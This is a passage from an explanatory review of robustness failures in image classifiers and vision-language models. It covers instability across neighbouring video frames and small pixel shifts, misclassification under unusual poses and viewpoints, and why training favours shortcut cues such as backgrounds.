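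Neighbouring frames aren't always similar, especially when the camera moves quickly. Four expert annotators therefore compared each neighbour with its anchor and rejected it if the object, background or blur had changed significantly, or if a distinctive feature such as a dog's face was visible in only one frame. They looked at one pair at a time because people easily miss changes when they watch a sequence. They discussed doubtful cases together and kept a neighbour only if a strict majority found it similar.

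The annotators accepted 81% of the pairs. The resulting sets are ImageNet-Vid-Robust, with 1,109 anchors, and YTBB-Robust, with 2,030. The annotators also added missing labels to 41% of the accepted YTBB anchors. Both sets use broad classes that cover many ImageNet classes, so switching from one dog breed to another shouldn't count as an error.

The metric, pm-k (for "plus or minus k"), counts an anchor as correct only if the classifier is right on every accepted frame within k frames of it:

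accuracy at pm-k = (1/N) Σ_i min_b [f(b) = y_i]

N is the number of anchors, y_i is the label of anchor i, and b runs over that anchor's accepted neighbours. The bracket is 1 if the classifier's label f(b) is correct and 0 if not, so a single wrong frame makes the minimum zero. Shankar and colleagues used k = 10.

| Model | ImageNet-Vid-Robust, anchor | All frames within 10 | YTBB-Robust, anchor | All frames within 10 |
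|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet | 67.5% | 52.5% | 57.0% | 43.8% |
| ResNeXt-101 with adversarial training | 54.3% | 40.8% | 53.6% | 43.2% |
| ResNet-50 trained further on video frames | 80.8% | 65.7% | 91.4% | 82.0% |
| ResNet-152 trained further on video frames | 84.8% | 70.2% | 92.9% | 84.7% |

For the ordinary ResNet-50, the drops of 15.0 and 13.2 points mean that about 22% and 23% of the anchors it classified correctly had a neighbour it misclassified. The paper reports median drops of 16 and 10 points across all its classifiers, but most models in its full YTBB-Robust list lost between 13 and 17 points. Training with artificial noise, blur or compression did not substantially reduce the drops.

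Human reviewers removed frames that looked clearly different, but these explain only a small part of the loss. Keeping them would have increased the best network's accuracy drop by 1.8 points on ImageNet-Vid-Robust and 1.1 points on YTBB-Robust. The remaining frames can still be slightly blurred, and some are hard for many networks. Accuracy still fell substantially when the researchers tested every model on the same neighbour for each anchor, the one that most models got wrong.

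Pm-k measures only whether the label was right, so near ties could still have caused many of the flips in these videos. In the examples Shankar and colleagues show, the classifier's confidence changed substantially between frames, but they chose these examples for illustration.

Object detectors also did worse on neighbouring frames. They are usually scored by mean average precision, which combines how many objects a detector finds with how many of its boxes are right. This score was 12.5 to 15.7 points lower on the worst neighbouring frames than on the anchors. One detector labelled a fox correctly in the anchor but labelled it a sheep in a nearby frame. Scoring only the position of the boxes still gave drops of 10.6 to 12.4 points, so the detectors were also locating objects less accurately.

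### Why Gu and colleagues found smaller losses

Gu, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *Using Videos to Evaluate Image Model Robustness*, used one of the same video collections at about the same time. Their best classifiers lost only about 3% in accuracy on frames up to 0.3 seconds away. They measured how often a classifier that was right on one frame was also right on a frame exactly k frames earlier or later. This gives the chance of an error on one particular nearby frame, while pm-k counts an error on any of up to 20 nearby frames as a failure.

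Error rate per frame and pm-10 accuracy can diverge. Suppose a test has ten videos, each with one anchor frame and 20 neighbouring frames, and a classifier gets every anchor right but makes ten errors among the 200 neighbours. The error rate on the neighbours is 5% however the errors are spread, but pm-10 accuracy is 90% if all ten are in one video and zero if there is one in each.

Shankar and colleagues criticise the other study for not having people review the frames. The objection is fair, but it can't explain the smaller loss, since including dissimilar frames should make the measured loss larger. Both results can be right. Pm-k is the appropriate measure for a system that brakes or raises an alarm based on a single frame, while the error rate per frame suits a system that counts animals over a whole recording.

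### Averaging over frames and training on video

If wrong labels last only a frame or two, averaging the probabilities over several frames will remove many of them. Suppose a classifier gives "alligator" 70% and "cliff" 10% in four frames, but 5% and 90% in a fifth. The averages are 57% and 26%, so the label stays "alligator". Averaging also helps with aliasing. In Zhang's row of eight numbers, the average was 0.5 in one position and 1 in the other, so an object that moves through both gives an average of 0.75 over time.

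Averaging fails if the errors last for several frames. With three "cliff" frames out of five, the averaged prediction is still "cliff", by 58% to 31%. Errors probably cluster in certain videos. If each of 20 neighbouring frames had an independent 3% chance of being wrong, 46% of anchor frames would have at least one wrong neighbour, about twice the share observed for the ordinary ResNet-50. Averaging also delays the response when a new object appears, because the earlier frames still count. At 30 frames a second, five frames take a sixth of a second, which may matter in a car.

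Training on video frames raised accuracy considerably but had less effect on stability. For ResNet-50 on ImageNet-Vid-Robust, the accuracy drop was 15.0 points before such training and 15.1 after. Because the network classified more anchors correctly, the share of correctly classified anchors with a misclassified neighbour fell slightly, from about 22% to 19%. On YTBB-Robust, this share fell from 23% to 10%. The networks learned from the training frames how objects look in video, but the loss still treated each frame separately, so it did not reward giving neighbours the same label.

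Gu and colleagues tried several training techniques on twelve network designs and found none that improved stability in all of them. More accurate networks were generally more stable.

### Shifts of a few pixels in vision-language models

Vision-language models usually cut the picture into patches, which is a form of subsampling with a step as wide as the patch. Moving the picture by two pixels changes the contents of every patch. *Questioning the Stability of Visual Question Answering* (Rosenfeld, Glazer and Fetaya, 2025) gives an example in which Qwen2.5-VL correctly answered that a picture contained two monarch butterflies, but answered "no" after the picture was shifted by two pixels. Its probabilities changed by a large amount, so the two answers were not nearly tied.

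For the main test, the researchers used questions about photographs, with a short fixed set of possible answers. They shifted each photograph sideways by up to 16 pixels, in steps of four, and moved the strip cut off at one edge to the opposite edge.

| Model | Answers that changed | Pictures with at least one changed answer |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 7B | 4% | 11% |
| InternVL3.5 8B | 5% | 14% |
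| Phi-3.5 Vision | 5% | 14% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 6% | 17% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 7% | 17% |
| GPT-4o | 8% | 19% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 3B | 8% | 24% |

The two columns differ in the same way as the two video measures. If each of the eight shifts per picture independently had a 6% chance of changing the answer, 39% of pictures would be affected. For Qwen2.5-VL 7B, only 17% are, so the instability is concentrated in certain pictures. Models were also right much more often on pictures where their answer never changed, and the stability of small open models helped to predict which questions larger closed models would get right. Changing a picture slightly and asking again is therefore a simple way to find doubtful answers.

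The rates for Gemini and GPT-4o come from only 560 pictures. Hosted models can also give different answers to identical requests, which may account for some of the changes. Both models are old, and current models may have different rates.

Newer open models have related weaknesses. In *VLM-RobustBench*, Saxena, Suglia and Minervini (2026) applied 49 kinds of change to the pictures in two sets of multiple-choice questions and tested models such as Qwen3-VL and Molmo2. On the more visual set, strong darkening reduced accuracy by only 1.6 points on average, while a mild "glass blur", which scrambles nearby pixels, reduced it by 8.1. Resampling and elastic distortion reduced accuracy the most, by up to 34 points. Most mild changes did little harm, and larger models weren't consistently more robust.

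Saxena and colleagues call the models "spatially fragile". Their results only partly support this, because glass blur and some forms of resampling also destroy detail. Accuracy can also stay steady while individual predictions change, because changes from wrong to right cancel out changes from right to wrong.

### Single-try and consistent accuracy

In *Humanity's First Exam* (November 2026), Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues tested how consistently 18 current models answer easy questions. The exam's 544 questions come in families of four close variants, some with text only and some with pictures. For one question, models have to count the coffee mugs at the front of a picture that have no steam rising from them.

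| Average or range for the five best models | Score |
|---|---|
| Correct on a single try | 96–98% |
| Consistently correct across repeated tries and variants | 85.8% on average, from 80.5% to 92.4% |

Independent errors are enough to produce a gap of this kind, because a model that is right 97% of the time gets four answers in a row right only 89% of the time. The gap was far larger for weaker models. Across all 18 models, the gap between solving a family at least once and solving it consistently ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 points.

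Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and more reasoning time helped much less with perception than with text and symbols. The exam shows that the best models of late 2026 still make occasional mistakes on pictures that people find easy, and that a single try misses many of them. It doesn't test small shifts directly, because repeated tries use the same picture and the variants can change the question.

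We should expect lower failure rates in everyday use, because Kelly and colleagues built each family around a question that at least one of five recent models had already got wrong. The rates may also fall quickly. According to Google's *We're launching Humanity's First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon*, the leading models made significant progress on the exam in the six months before its release.

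## Familiar objects seen from unfamiliar angles

A convolutional network's filters respond to the same pattern wherever it appears in the frame, so moving an object across the frame should not change its label, apart from the instability that subsampling causes. Rotation changes the pattern itself, and no layer of a convolutional network compensates for it. If the camera tilts, a filter for horizontal edges no longer matches edges that used to be horizontal, although every visible part of the object stays in view. Rotation in depth, such as a bus turning a corner, also hides some surfaces and reveals others.

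The view of an object can change quickly as it turns. Suppose a box-shaped bus is 12 metres long and 2.5 metres wide, and a distant camera faces its front. After the bus turns by an angle θ, the front takes up a width of 2.5 cos θ metres in the view and the side takes up 12 sin θ metres.

| Turn | Visible width of the front | Visible width of the side | Side's share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
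| 0° | 2.5 m | 0 m | 0% |
| 10° | 2.5 m | 2.1 m | 46% |
| 30° | 2.2 m | 6.0 m | 73% |
| 90° | 0 m | 12.0 m | 100% |

When a bus seen head-on turns by only 10°, its previously hidden side makes up nearly half of what is visible. A network that averages evidence over the grid then gets much of its evidence from that side. The same turn from a side view matters far less, because the front adds only 0.4 metres to a side almost 12 metres wide.

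A network can learn that both surfaces belong to a bus if the training photographs show both. But most web photographs show objects from only a few views. *Objaverse* (2022), which introduced a large collection of 3D models, reports that ImageNet's objects mostly face the camera in their usual orientation. In the paper's test, CLIP models recognised an object in at least one of 12 random orientations far more often than in a single random one.

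### Random poses of 3D models

Alcorn, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Strike (with) a Pose*, used graphics software to show familiar objects in every possible pose. They bought about 100 3D models and kept the 30 most realistic, each from a different ImageNet class found in traffic, such as "school bus" or "traffic light". They used a plain background so that the network could not rely on the surroundings. The Inception-v3 network correctly classified 83% of the ordinary views, 36 per object, compared with 77% of ImageNet photographs, so the artificial look of the pictures was not a problem.

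The researchers then gave each object random rotations, positions and distances. For the median object, the network was right in only 3.09% of these poses. Distance accounts for some of the errors, because most of the correct answers came when the object was close to the camera. Across the 30 objects, the network predicted 990 of ImageNet's 1,000 labels, 797 of them at least once with more than 70% confidence.

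Alcorn and colleagues measured how small a change in pose was enough to make the network mislabel an object. They started from 100 correctly labelled poses of each object and changed one aspect of the pose at a time, trying 100 random values each time. The table gives the medians.

| What changed | Random values that caused an error | Smallest change that caused an error |
|---|---|---|
| Turn to the left or right (yaw) | 69% | 10.3° |
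| Tilt forwards or backwards (pitch) | 83% | 8.0° |
| Tilt to one side (roll) | 81% | 9.2° |
| Distance from the camera | 81% | 5.4% change in size |
| Horizontal position | 42% | 2 pixels |
| Vertical position | 49% | 4.5 pixels |

The last column gives the nearest value that changed the label, so it doesn't mean that most 8° tilts do. The starting poses were chosen at random from those the network classified correctly, typically with only about 41% confidence. Predictions should be more stable for an ordinary front view.

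The researchers also searched for poses that would produce a particular wrong label t. If w is the pose, R(w) the resulting picture and f_t the network's probability for t, the search looks for

w* = argmax_w f_t(R(w))

Ordinary graphics software doesn't compute the slope of this function, so the researchers estimated it by slightly raising and lowering each number in the pose and comparing the results. They then moved the object step by step in the direction that made label t more likely. For each object, they tried the 50 wrong labels that had been most frequent in the random poses. The search reached the chosen label in a median of 92% of attempts, compared with 78% for random sampling.

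ResNet-50 also misclassified 99.4% of the poses that Inception-v3 had got wrong with high confidence. This is little evidence of shared weaknesses, since a network that misclassifies about 97% of all random poses would get almost as many of these wrong by chance. ResNet-50 gave the same wrong label as Inception-v3 in 27.7% of cases, which is stronger evidence because 999 wrong labels were possible. Inception-v3 was far more accurate on ball-like objects, which look much the same from every side.

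### ObjectNet's photographs of household objects

To control the pose of real objects, Barbu, Mayo and colleagues (2019) paid 5,982 online workers to photograph things in their own homes for *ObjectNet*. For each photograph, the researchers' software randomly chose one of four rooms, one of three camera angles and one of 50 rotations. It then showed an animated box with labelled faces, such as the front and top of a chair, and the worker turned the object to match. Workers could do this to within about 20°. The researchers rejected almost half of the 95,824 photographs. The remaining 50,000 cover 313 classes, 113 of which are also in ImageNet.

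Six ImageNet-trained networks, from AlexNet to 2018 designs, scored 40 to 45 percentage points lower on ObjectNet than on ImageNet pictures of the same 113 classes. In a preliminary test, seven people scored about 95%.

Barbu and colleagues then compared ResNet-152's accuracy in the best and worst settings of each control. The gap was about 15 points for the room, 20 for the rotation and 15 for the camera angle. These figures are probably far too high, because the researchers ranked the settings separately for each class before averaging, which turns chance differences into a gap. Each class has about 160 photographs, or 53 per camera angle. At ResNet-152's overall accuracy of 29%, a score based on that many photographs has a standard error of about 6 points. Even if the camera angle made no difference, the best of three such scores would on average be up to 10 points above the worst. For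 the four rooms, chance alone could produce a gap of almost 15 points.

The overall drop is much too large to be chance, but the experiment doesn't establish how much of it comes from pose. Some of it probably comes from the style of the photographs. When the researchers retrained ResNet-152's last layer on eight ObjectNet pictures per class, its accuracy rose from 29% to 39%. That 10-point gain is small compared with the roughly 37 points that eight pictures per class added on 11 other datasets. With 64 pictures per class, accuracy reached only 50%.

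Borji objected in *ObjectNet Dataset* (2020) that Barbu and colleagues had given the networks whole, cluttered scenes instead of images cropped to the objects. This mixes finding an object with naming it. In the detector experiment by Janouskova and colleagues, cropping to the object raised ConvNeXt's score on ObjectNet, but only to 39%, so clutter can't explain many of the errors. In *Contemplating real-world object classification* (2021), Borji recommended removing backgrounds and accepting a label for any object in the picture, but still considered ObjectNet a great test of models in realistic situations.

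### Searching for the worst viewpoints

Someone using a classifier on a particular object may need to know which views of it the classifier is most likely to get wrong. *ViewFool* (Dong, Ruan and colleagues, 2022) searches for these views. The method first trains a neural radiance field (NeRF) on about 100 pictures of the object. A NeRF is a network that represents the colour and density at each point in space, and it can produce a realistic picture of the object from a new camera position.

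A viewpoint v consists of six numbers, three for the camera's rotation and three for its position. Let R(v) be the picture from that viewpoint, f the classifier, y the correct label and L the classification loss. ViewFool looks for the probability distribution p over viewpoints that maximises

E_p[L(f(R(v)), y)] + λ × H(p), where H(p) = −E_p[log p(v)]

The first term is the average loss, which is high when the classifier is wrong. On its own, it would favour putting all the probability on the single worst viewpoint. The second term, weighted by λ, is the entropy of the distribution, which rises as the viewpoints spread out. The spread is useful because nobody can place a real camera at exactly the right point, and because the reconstruction differs slightly from the object.

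In each round, the program draws 50 viewpoints from the distribution and shifts it towards those with a high loss. After 100 rounds, the centre of the distribution serves as the worst viewpoint. Dong and colleagues tested this on 100 3D models:

| Views | Errors of ResNet-50 | Errors of the vision transformer ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary views | 19% | 21% |
| Random views within the search range | 54% | 48% |
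| Worst view, NeRF picture | 98% | 92% |
| Worst view, picture of the original 3D model | 91% | 88% |

The error rate for random views is far below the 97% that Alcorn and colleagues found, mainly because the search range excluded very distant objects and some rotations. A classifier's error rate across poses therefore means little without a description of the poses tested.

The harmful views span a range of angles. With λ at 0.01, the horizontal angles in the distribution had a standard deviation of about 22°, and ResNet-50 still misclassified 89% of the views drawn from it. The method also worked on real objects. Dong and colleagues filmed eight of them from around the predicted worst viewpoint, and ResNet-50 misclassified between 81% and 100% of the frames for seven. It labelled a school bus "harmonica" and a pineapple "plate". It made no errors on the eighth object, an orange, which looks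 the same from all sides.

The researchers published 10,000 of the harmful views as a test set, ImageNet-V. The search had targeted ResNet-50, so the test set is biased against similar networks, as ImageNet-A is. Most of the 40 classifiers they tried scored 70% to 80% on ordinary views of the same objects, but even the best on ImageNet-V, a large vision transformer, scored only 49.85%.

### Training on more viewpoints

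Harmful views can also serve as training data. *Towards Viewpoint Invariant Visual Recognition via Adversarial Training* (2023) presents this as a contest between a search for viewpoints and the training of the network's weights W:

min_W max_p E_p[L(f_W(R(v)), y)]

The inner step finds viewpoints on which the current network fails, and the outer step adjusts the weights to reduce the loss on them. ViewFool is poorly suited to the inner step because it takes about 11 hours per object on one graphics processor, including the NeRF. It also describes the harmful views of an object with a single bell curve. If a network fails on views from above and from below, one curve can't cover both groups well, and training then protects the network only against that search. The 2023 paper therefore uses a faster search that finds a more diverse set of views.

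Even with a good search, what the network learns about one object may not carry over to another. Alcorn and colleagues tested this by adding misclassified poses of their 30 objects to AlexNet's training data:

| Random poses of | Error before | Error after |
|---|---|---|
| The 30 training objects | 99.67% | 6.7% |
| Seven other objects from the same classes | 99.81% | 89.2% |

AlexNet learned to recognise the training objects from almost any angle but hardly improved on objects outside the training set. It had only one 3D model per class, so it could learn what a particular fire engine looks like from below without learning anything general about fire engines.

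Madan, Henry and colleagues (2020), in *When and how CNNs generalize to out-of-distribution category-viewpoint combinations*, studied what kind of training data does help. They arranged their pictures in a grid, with a row for each category and a column for each viewpoint. In one dataset, the rows were five car models and the columns were five ranges of horizontal angle. They set aside one cell in every row and column for testing, so a network might have to recognise a Ford Thunderbird from the side after seeing it only from other angles.

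They then trained networks on more and more of the remaining cells, keeping the total number of pictures the same. The networks had to name both the category and the viewpoint. As the number of training cells grew, the combined score for the two tasks fell slightly on familiar combinations and rose substantially on unseen ones. The researchers checked that this benefit from greater variety was not simply due to the training angles moving closer to the test angles.

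Networks also did much better on unseen combinations when separate networks learned the category and the viewpoint. Madan and colleagues explain this by how specialised the individual features ("neurons") become. For a neuron that responds most to one category, they calculate

- selectivity, S = (â − ā)/(â + ā), where â is its average response to that category and ā its average response to the others
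- invariance, I = 1 − (highest response − lowest response), comparing its responses to that category across viewpoints
- specialisation, √(S × I)

In an invented example, one neuron responds to the Thunderbird at 0.7 to 0.9 from every angle, averaging 0.8, and to other cars at 0.2. Its selectivity is 0.6, its invariance 0.8 and its specialisation 0.69. A second neuron responds to the Thunderbird at 1.0 from the front, 0.6 from another angle and 0 from the other three, averaging 0.32, and to other cars at 0.08. Its selectivity is also 0.6, but its invariance and specialisation are zero, and it can't help to recognise the car from the side.

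Specialisation rose along with accuracy on unseen combinations, which fits the explanation but doesn't prove that one causes the other. The test is also easier than recognising an overturned bus, because every viewpoint in it appeared in training with some of the other categories, while ImageNet has few pictures of any vehicle from below.

### Pose compared with other causes of error

In ordinary photographs, pose matters much less. Youbi Idrissi, Bouchacourt and colleagues (2022), in *ImageNet-X*, had trained annotators compare each of ImageNet's 50,000 validation pictures with three typical pictures of the same class. The annotators marked which of 16 factors differed, such as pose, background, texture or lighting, and described the main difference in words. The researchers used these descriptions to pick one main factor per picture. They then calculated an error ratio for each factor:

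error ratio = error rate on pictures with this factor / error rate on all pictures

A vision transformer with 84% accuracy had an error rate of 16% overall, but 2.02 to 2.11 times that, or up to about 34%, for texture, partly hidden objects and unusual subtypes of a class. Pose was among the factors it handled best. Youbi Idrissi and colleagues examined 2,200 models and found much the same strengths and weaknesses across designs and training methods.

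This is consistent with the results from 3D models. The annotators marked a different pose in about 80% of the pictures, so the factor mostly covers everyday variation, such as a dog facing left or an object in a different part of the frame. An overturned school bus would also count, but such pictures are too rare to affect the average. The high ratios for some other factors are less certain, because they rest on few pictures (texture was the main factor in only 283) and because ImageNet's own labels are less reliable for the factors on which models do worst.

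The researchers also trained ResNet-50 many times with different strengths of three common training techniques. Pose was a factor in a smaller share of the errors when random cropping was stronger, but in a larger share when colour distortion and blur were stronger. The increase may occur because colour distortion and blur make networks rely more on shape, as Hermann and colleagues had found, and an object's outline changes when it turns.

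### People and models on rotated objects

People recognise rotated objects very well if they have time. In *A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses*, Ollikka, Abbas and colleagues (2024) showed people 51 objects without a background, both upright and in random rotations. Viewers chose between the correct label and one wrong label, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. One group of 12 people saw each picture for 40 milliseconds and another for 150 milliseconds. Flickering coloured squares followed each picture to interrupt further processing. They later saw the same pictures with no time limit.

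| Viewer | Upright | Rotated |
|---|---|---|
| People, no time limit | 98.0% | 98.9% |
| People, 150 milliseconds | 98.0% | 88.4% |
| People, 40 milliseconds | 90.2% | 69.8% |
| Five image classifiers, average | 99.6% | 67.1% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 92.2% | 45.8% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 94.1% | 62.5% |
| SigLIP | 98.0% | 84.0% |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 84.8% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 98.0% | 96.6% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 100% | 97.7% |

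The comparison is somewhat unfair to the networks because another network, EfficientNet, had misclassified almost half of the rotated pictures, and the wrong labels also came from EfficientNet's outputs. The gap is smaller than in the table, but still present, on the rotated pictures that EfficientNet got right, where the five classifiers averaged 80.0% and people with no time limit were almost perfect.

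Ollikka and colleagues chose EfficientNet because it had done best in a comparison of 37 networks by Abbas and Deny. It failed on 14.5% of random poses, a small fraction of the error rate that Alcorn and colleagues measured for Inception-v3, though they used different objects and a different range of poses. According to Ollikka and colleagues, the networks Abbas and Deny compared did worst when an object was turned 90° from its usual pose. Training on tilted pictures helped with rotation in the picture plane, but the networks still had trouble with rotation in depth.

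With only 40 milliseconds, people were about as accurate as the classifiers, but they made different mistakes. To measure this, the researchers compared how often two viewers were both right or both wrong (c_obs) with how often this would happen by chance (c_exp):

κ = (c_obs − c_exp)/(1 − c_exp)

Two viewers who are each right 70% of the time would agree by chance on 58% of the pictures, either both right or both wrong (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3). If they agreed on 79%, κ would be 0.5. The networks agreed significantly more with one another than with people. All five called a stretcher a "matchstick", perhaps because of its thin legs, while most people recognised it from its overall structure. People had more trouble with a jellyfish, which looks like a lampshade at a glance.

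The results suggest that people do some extra processing on unusual views. Signals may travel back from later to earlier parts of the visual system, which the classifiers' single pass from input to output doesn't allow, or the brain may need time to collect enough information. The condition without a time limit exaggerates the benefit of time, because people could read the two labels while looking at the picture and had already seen it once. Neither advantage applied at 150 milliseconds, but accuracy was still almost 19 points higher than at 40 milliseconds.

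Vision-language models' scores ranged from human level to worse than guessing. Claude 3 Opus's score may be low partly because the researchers counted any answer other than the two labels as wrong. They suggest that the better models may check each label against the picture, as people can, or may have had different training data. SigLIP only measures how well a picture matches a label, yet it did about as well as GPT-4o, so a model can score 84% without such checking.

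These models date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may do better. Saxena and colleagues included rotated and flipped pictures in their tests of open models such as Qwen3-VL and Molmo2. On the more visual set of questions, flipping the picture upside down hurt performance more than 39 of 42 strong distortions, including heavy noise and compression. They conclude that the models have learned a bias towards upright pictures. A flip hides no surfaces, so this result doesn't show how the models handle rotation in depth. Some of the drop may also come from the questions, since a flip swaps top and bottom and makes writing hard to read.

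## Why training favours easy cues and what weakens the preference

When a dog is small and blurred, snow in the background can be stronger evidence about the label than the dog itself, as the log-odds formula showed. But classifiers also rely on background or texture in clear photographs, where the object alone would be enough to determine the label. This happens because of how training changes the weights.

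In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) define a shortcut as a decision rule that works on the training pictures and on test pictures from the same source, but fails on other pictures that the intended rule would handle. In their demonstration, a small network learned to tell stars from moons. The stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons were in the other two corners. The network did well on new pictures with this layout, but its accuracy fell to chance when location no longer matched shape. Counting white pixels would also have worked on the training pictures, since the moons were smaller, so nothing in the training data marked shape as the intended rule.

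Choosing models by ordinary test accuracy can favour those that rely on shortcuts. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) proves a trade-off between avoiding a spurious cue and keeping test loss low.

### A two-feature model

A model with only two features can show the preference. Each picture has a label y of +1 or −1. The background feature b is also +1 or −1, and it agrees with the label in 95% of pictures. The object feature o is 0.2 times the label, so it always agrees with the label but is weak. The average over the grid is weak in the same way when an object covers few positions. The score is s = w_b × b + w_o × o, and its sign gives the predicted label. The cross-entropy loss for two classes is log(1 + exp(−ys)).

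One step of training changes each weight by the learning rate times the average of

y × feature × 1/(1 + exp(ys))

The last factor is the probability that the model gives to the wrong label. It is 0.5 for every picture when both weights are zero, so the first changes, at a learning rate of 1, are

- background: 0.5 × (0.95 − 0.05) = 0.45
- object: 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10

Consider a picture in which the background disagrees with the label. After this step, its score in favour of the correct label is −0.45 + 0.2 × 0.10 = −0.43, so the model gets it wrong. The next steps make this worse (figures rounded):

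| Steps | Background weight | Object weight | Score for the correct label when the cues conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.9 | 0.5 | −1.8 |
| 30 | 2.5 | 1.0 | −2.3 |
| 1,000 | 1.7 | 12.2 | +0.8 |

The model misclassifies every conflicting picture until about step 600. It classifies the other 95% correctly long before then, after which they contribute little to further changes, and the conflicting pictures gradually raise the object weight.

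Very long training cures this model. With a loss of this kind, the proportions of the weights approach those of the maximum-margin solution, which has the smallest sum of squared weights that gives every training picture a score of at least 1 for its correct label. There are two conditions, one for each kind of picture:

w_b + 0.2 w_o ≥ 1 and −w_b + 0.2 w_o ≥ 1

Adding the two conditions gives 0.4 w_o ≥ 2, so the object weight must be at least 5. An object weight of 5 and a background weight of 0 meet both, and no smaller weights do.

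Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020), in *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, analysed the same kind of model and proved that the background's share of the score shrinks extremely slowly, in proportion to 1/ln t, where t is the training time. It shrinks more slowly the more often the background agrees with the label. In the example above, the weights after a million steps would be about 1.5 and 49.

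They also found the effect in real networks. They made two versions of each picture in a small CIFAR-10 training set, one with a coloured line that agreed with the class and one with a line that disagreed. They then added copies of the agreeing versions until these outnumbered the others ten to one. The copies contain nothing new to fit, so they don't change the maximum-margin solution, but a ResNet trained on the larger set still relied more on the line.

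### Memorising the exceptions

Slow training can't be the whole explanation, because large networks often fit every training picture, including those where the cues conflict. They can do this without learning to recognise the object.

Suppose the two-feature model has 100 training pictures, 5 of them conflicting. Each picture also has a private feature of size 1 that no other picture shares. This feature represents the accidental details that let a large network recognise a particular photograph. All the solutions below fit every training picture, and training tends towards the one with the smallest sum of squares.

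| Solution | Background weight | Object weight | Private weights | Sum of squares | Score of a new conflicting picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object only | 0 | 5 | None | 25 | +1 |
| Background, with the exceptions memorised | 1 | 0 | Five of 2 | 21 | −1 |
| Smallest possible | 0.50 | 2.21 | Five of 1.06, 95 of 0.06 | 11.0 | −0.06 |

Memorising five exceptions requires a smaller solution than relying on the object alone. The smallest solution mixes the two strategies, but it still misclassifies new conflicting pictures because their private features were not in the training data. More training no longer helps, because training approaches this solution.

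Nagarajan and colleagues proved a more general result. Let r be the size of the weights needed to fit only the conflicting pictures without the background, divided by the size needed to fit all pictures that way. For a background feature of +1 or −1, the maximum-margin solution satisfies

1 − 2√r ≤ w_b ≤ 1/r − 1

In the model without private features, fitting one picture takes the same object weight as fitting a hundred, 5, so r is 1 and the background weight must be 0. If r is 0.04, the background weight is at least 0.6. Reversing the background then lowers a picture's score by at least 1.2, enough to turn a score of 1 into an error. In experiments on handwritten digits and CIFAR-10, fitting more pictures required larger weights, so r is small when few pictures conflict.

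The usual test of these ideas on photographs is Waterbirds, which Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*. They pasted photographs of birds onto land or water backgrounds. The task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds, and the background matches the bird in 95% of the 4,795 training pictures:

| | Land background | Water background |
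|---|---|---|
| Landbirds | 3,498 | 184 |
| Waterbirds | 56 | 1,057 |

The main measure is worst-group accuracy, which is the model's lowest accuracy on any of the four groups. A model that used only the background would correctly classify 95% of pictures like those in training, but its worst-group accuracy would be zero.

Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020), in *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations*, used Waterbirds to test whether larger models memorise the exceptions. They varied the number of features computed from a fixed ResNet-18 and gave rare groups more weight in the loss. Worst-group accuracy peaked at 73.4%, with only 90 features. Models large enough to fit every training picture reached at most 57.6%, although their average accuracy was higher. The results were similar on CelebA, a set of celebrity faces, where the task was to recognise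 blond hair and only 1% of the training pictures showed blond men. Worst-group accuracy was 74.4% for the smallest network and below 40% for the largest ones.

Giving rare groups more weight doesn't help a model that fits every picture, because the maximum-margin conditions stay the same. Removing pictures from the common groups does change those conditions. In the example with private features, keeping only 5 of the 95 agreeing pictures reduces the background weight to 0, and the model classifies new conflicting pictures correctly. The 2020 paper confirmed this on CelebA. Training a large network on a balanced 3.4% of the pictures raised its worst-group accuracy to 84.9%, and its average accuracy was about the same as the small network's.

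Larger models don't always rely more on spurious cues. In the paper's simulations, they did better even on the worst group when the groups were balanced. The proof assumes a linear model and at least 2,000 pictures in which the cue matches the label for every one in which it doesn't, a much stronger imbalance than in Waterbirds.

### Simplicity bias

In the two-feature model, the object is at a disadvantage only because its feature is small. A real object may also be harder to recognise than a background, since its shape depends on how its many parts fit together. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) studied this second disadvantage in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, measuring a feature's complexity by how many straight pieces a boundary needs to separate the classes as well as that feature allows. If all positive examples lie to the right of zero and all negative ones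 to the left, one piece is enough. If the two classes alternate in five bands along a line, the boundary needs four.

In one experiment, each picture combined a handwritten digit with a small photograph of a vehicle. A zero always came with a car and a one with a truck, so either half was enough to get the label right. The trained networks used only the digit. Shuffling the vehicles among the test pictures left accuracy essentially unchanged, while shuffling the digits reduced it to chance.

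The preference can even reduce accuracy on data like the training set. In an artificial dataset, the simplest feature allowed at most 95% accuracy and the more complex ones allowed 100%, but the networks still relied on the simplest. Neither averaging several networks nor adversarial training solved the problem.

These datasets make the difference in complexity unusually large and clear. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, point out that earlier work used semi-synthetic data because it is hard to define features in real photographs. The results make it plausible that simplicity helps explain the preference for texture and backgrounds, but they don't show how much it explains.

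### Training for the worst group

If conflicting pictures matter too little in the average loss, one remedy is to minimise a different loss. In their 2019 paper, Sagawa and colleagues trained networks to minimise the loss of the group with the highest loss:

min_W max_g L_g(W)

Here W is the network's weights and L_g is the average loss in group g. As long as waterbirds on land have the highest loss, relying more on the background raises that loss, even if it helps with the 95% of pictures whose background matches the bird.

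The method also needs something to prevent memorisation. Once a network fits every training picture, the loss is close to zero in all groups, including the worst one, so there is little left to improve. The researchers tried a strong penalty on large weights and also tried stopping training early.

| Training on Waterbirds | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 97.3% | 60.0% |
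| Worst-group loss | 97.4% | 76.9% |
| Ordinary, strong penalty | 95.7% | 21.3% |
| Worst-group loss, strong penalty | 96.6% | 84.6% |
| Ordinary, stopped early | 93.8% | 6.7% |
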